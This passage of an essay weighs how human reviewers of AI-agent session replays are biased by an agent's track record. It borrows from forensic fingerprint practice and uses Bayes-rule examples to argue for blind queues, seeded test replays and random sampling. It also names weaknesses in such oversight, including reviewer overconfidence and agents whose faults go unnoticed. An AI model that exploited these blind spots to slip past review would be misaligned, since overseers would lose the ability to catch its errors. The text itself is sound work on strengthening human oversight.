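Nobody appears to have tested a form like this, and it could make reviewers overconfident. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. An office could check for overconfidence by adding replays with known faults to the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are. Thompson cites a similar recommendation for fingerprint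 laboratories, where examiners wouldn't know which cases were tests.

### Whether hiding the record wastes it

Hiding which agent a reviewer is watching deprives her of a useful clue if, for example, one agent gets 1% of its sessions wrong and another gets 10% wrong. Forensic examiners have raised the same objection to withholding context, and *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the claim that context leads to more accurate decisions as a persistent counterargument.

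Thompson partly agrees. He modelled a simple legal system with one eyewitness and one fingerprint examiner, and counted a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The system did best if the examiner needed less evidence to declare a match when 90% of suspects were guilty, and more when 10% were. He still advises against adjusting the threshold case by case, partly because examiners depend on what the police tell them about the other evidence. This reason is weaker for AI agents, because a company can measure an agent's record.

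One procedure is to use an agent's record to decide which replays to review and how closely, but to keep it out of the description of what a replay shows. Suppose two agents have each run 1,000 sessions, with faults in 10% of one agent's sessions and 1% of the other's, and staff have time to review 1,000 sessions in total. A sample of 500 from each agent should contain 55 faulty sessions, while a sample of 900 from the worse agent and 100 from the better one should contain 91.

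The updating model supports keeping the record out of the description. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a session is faulty after a review are the odds beforehand, which come from the record, multiplied by the strength of the new evidence, which comes from the replay. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a manager can bring in the record after the review without losing information.

For the agent that fails 10% of the time, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 9. If reviewers flag 50% of faulty replays and 5% of sound ones, a flag is ten times as likely when there is a fault, so it raises the odds to 10 to 9, or a 53% chance. Now suppose the agent's poor record makes reviewers suspicious, and they flag 79% of faulty replays and 20% of sound ones. A flag is then only about four times as likely when there is a fault, so the true chance after a flag is about 31%. A manager who doesn't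 know about the change will still calculate 53%, which is too high because the record has influenced both the starting odds and the flag. The same effect is larger in Thompson's model of fingerprint matching, where lowering the threshold for declaring a match by about one standard deviation cuts the strength of a declared match from about 500 to 39.

But the same calculation shows that the reply is incomplete. With an agent that fails 1% of the time, a flag from the first set of reviewers means only a 9% chance of a fault. If the company uses the record only to choose replays, whoever acts on the flag will treat 9% and 53% alike, so that person also needs the record once the reviewer has finished. Reviewers can also give their confidence as a number, so that a manager can openly set a different cut-off for each agent. If a screenshot is too blurred to show the date, the reviewer should write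 "date not legible" and leave the guess to the manager.

Reviewers should still see some facts about an agent's past. If its screenshots often lag a few seconds behind its clicks, a screenshot showing 13 March is weaker evidence that 13 March was selected at that moment. The lag meets Thompson's test of relevance, unlike the agent's general success rate.

When staff choose replays by agents' records, they rarely check an agent with a good record, so its record can stay good because nobody finds its faults. Reviewers may also guess that they were sent a replay because the agent has a poor record, which would let the record influence their judgment again. Staff can limit both problems by adding a random sample of every agent's sessions to the same unlabelled queue and calculating each agent's fault rate from that sample alone.
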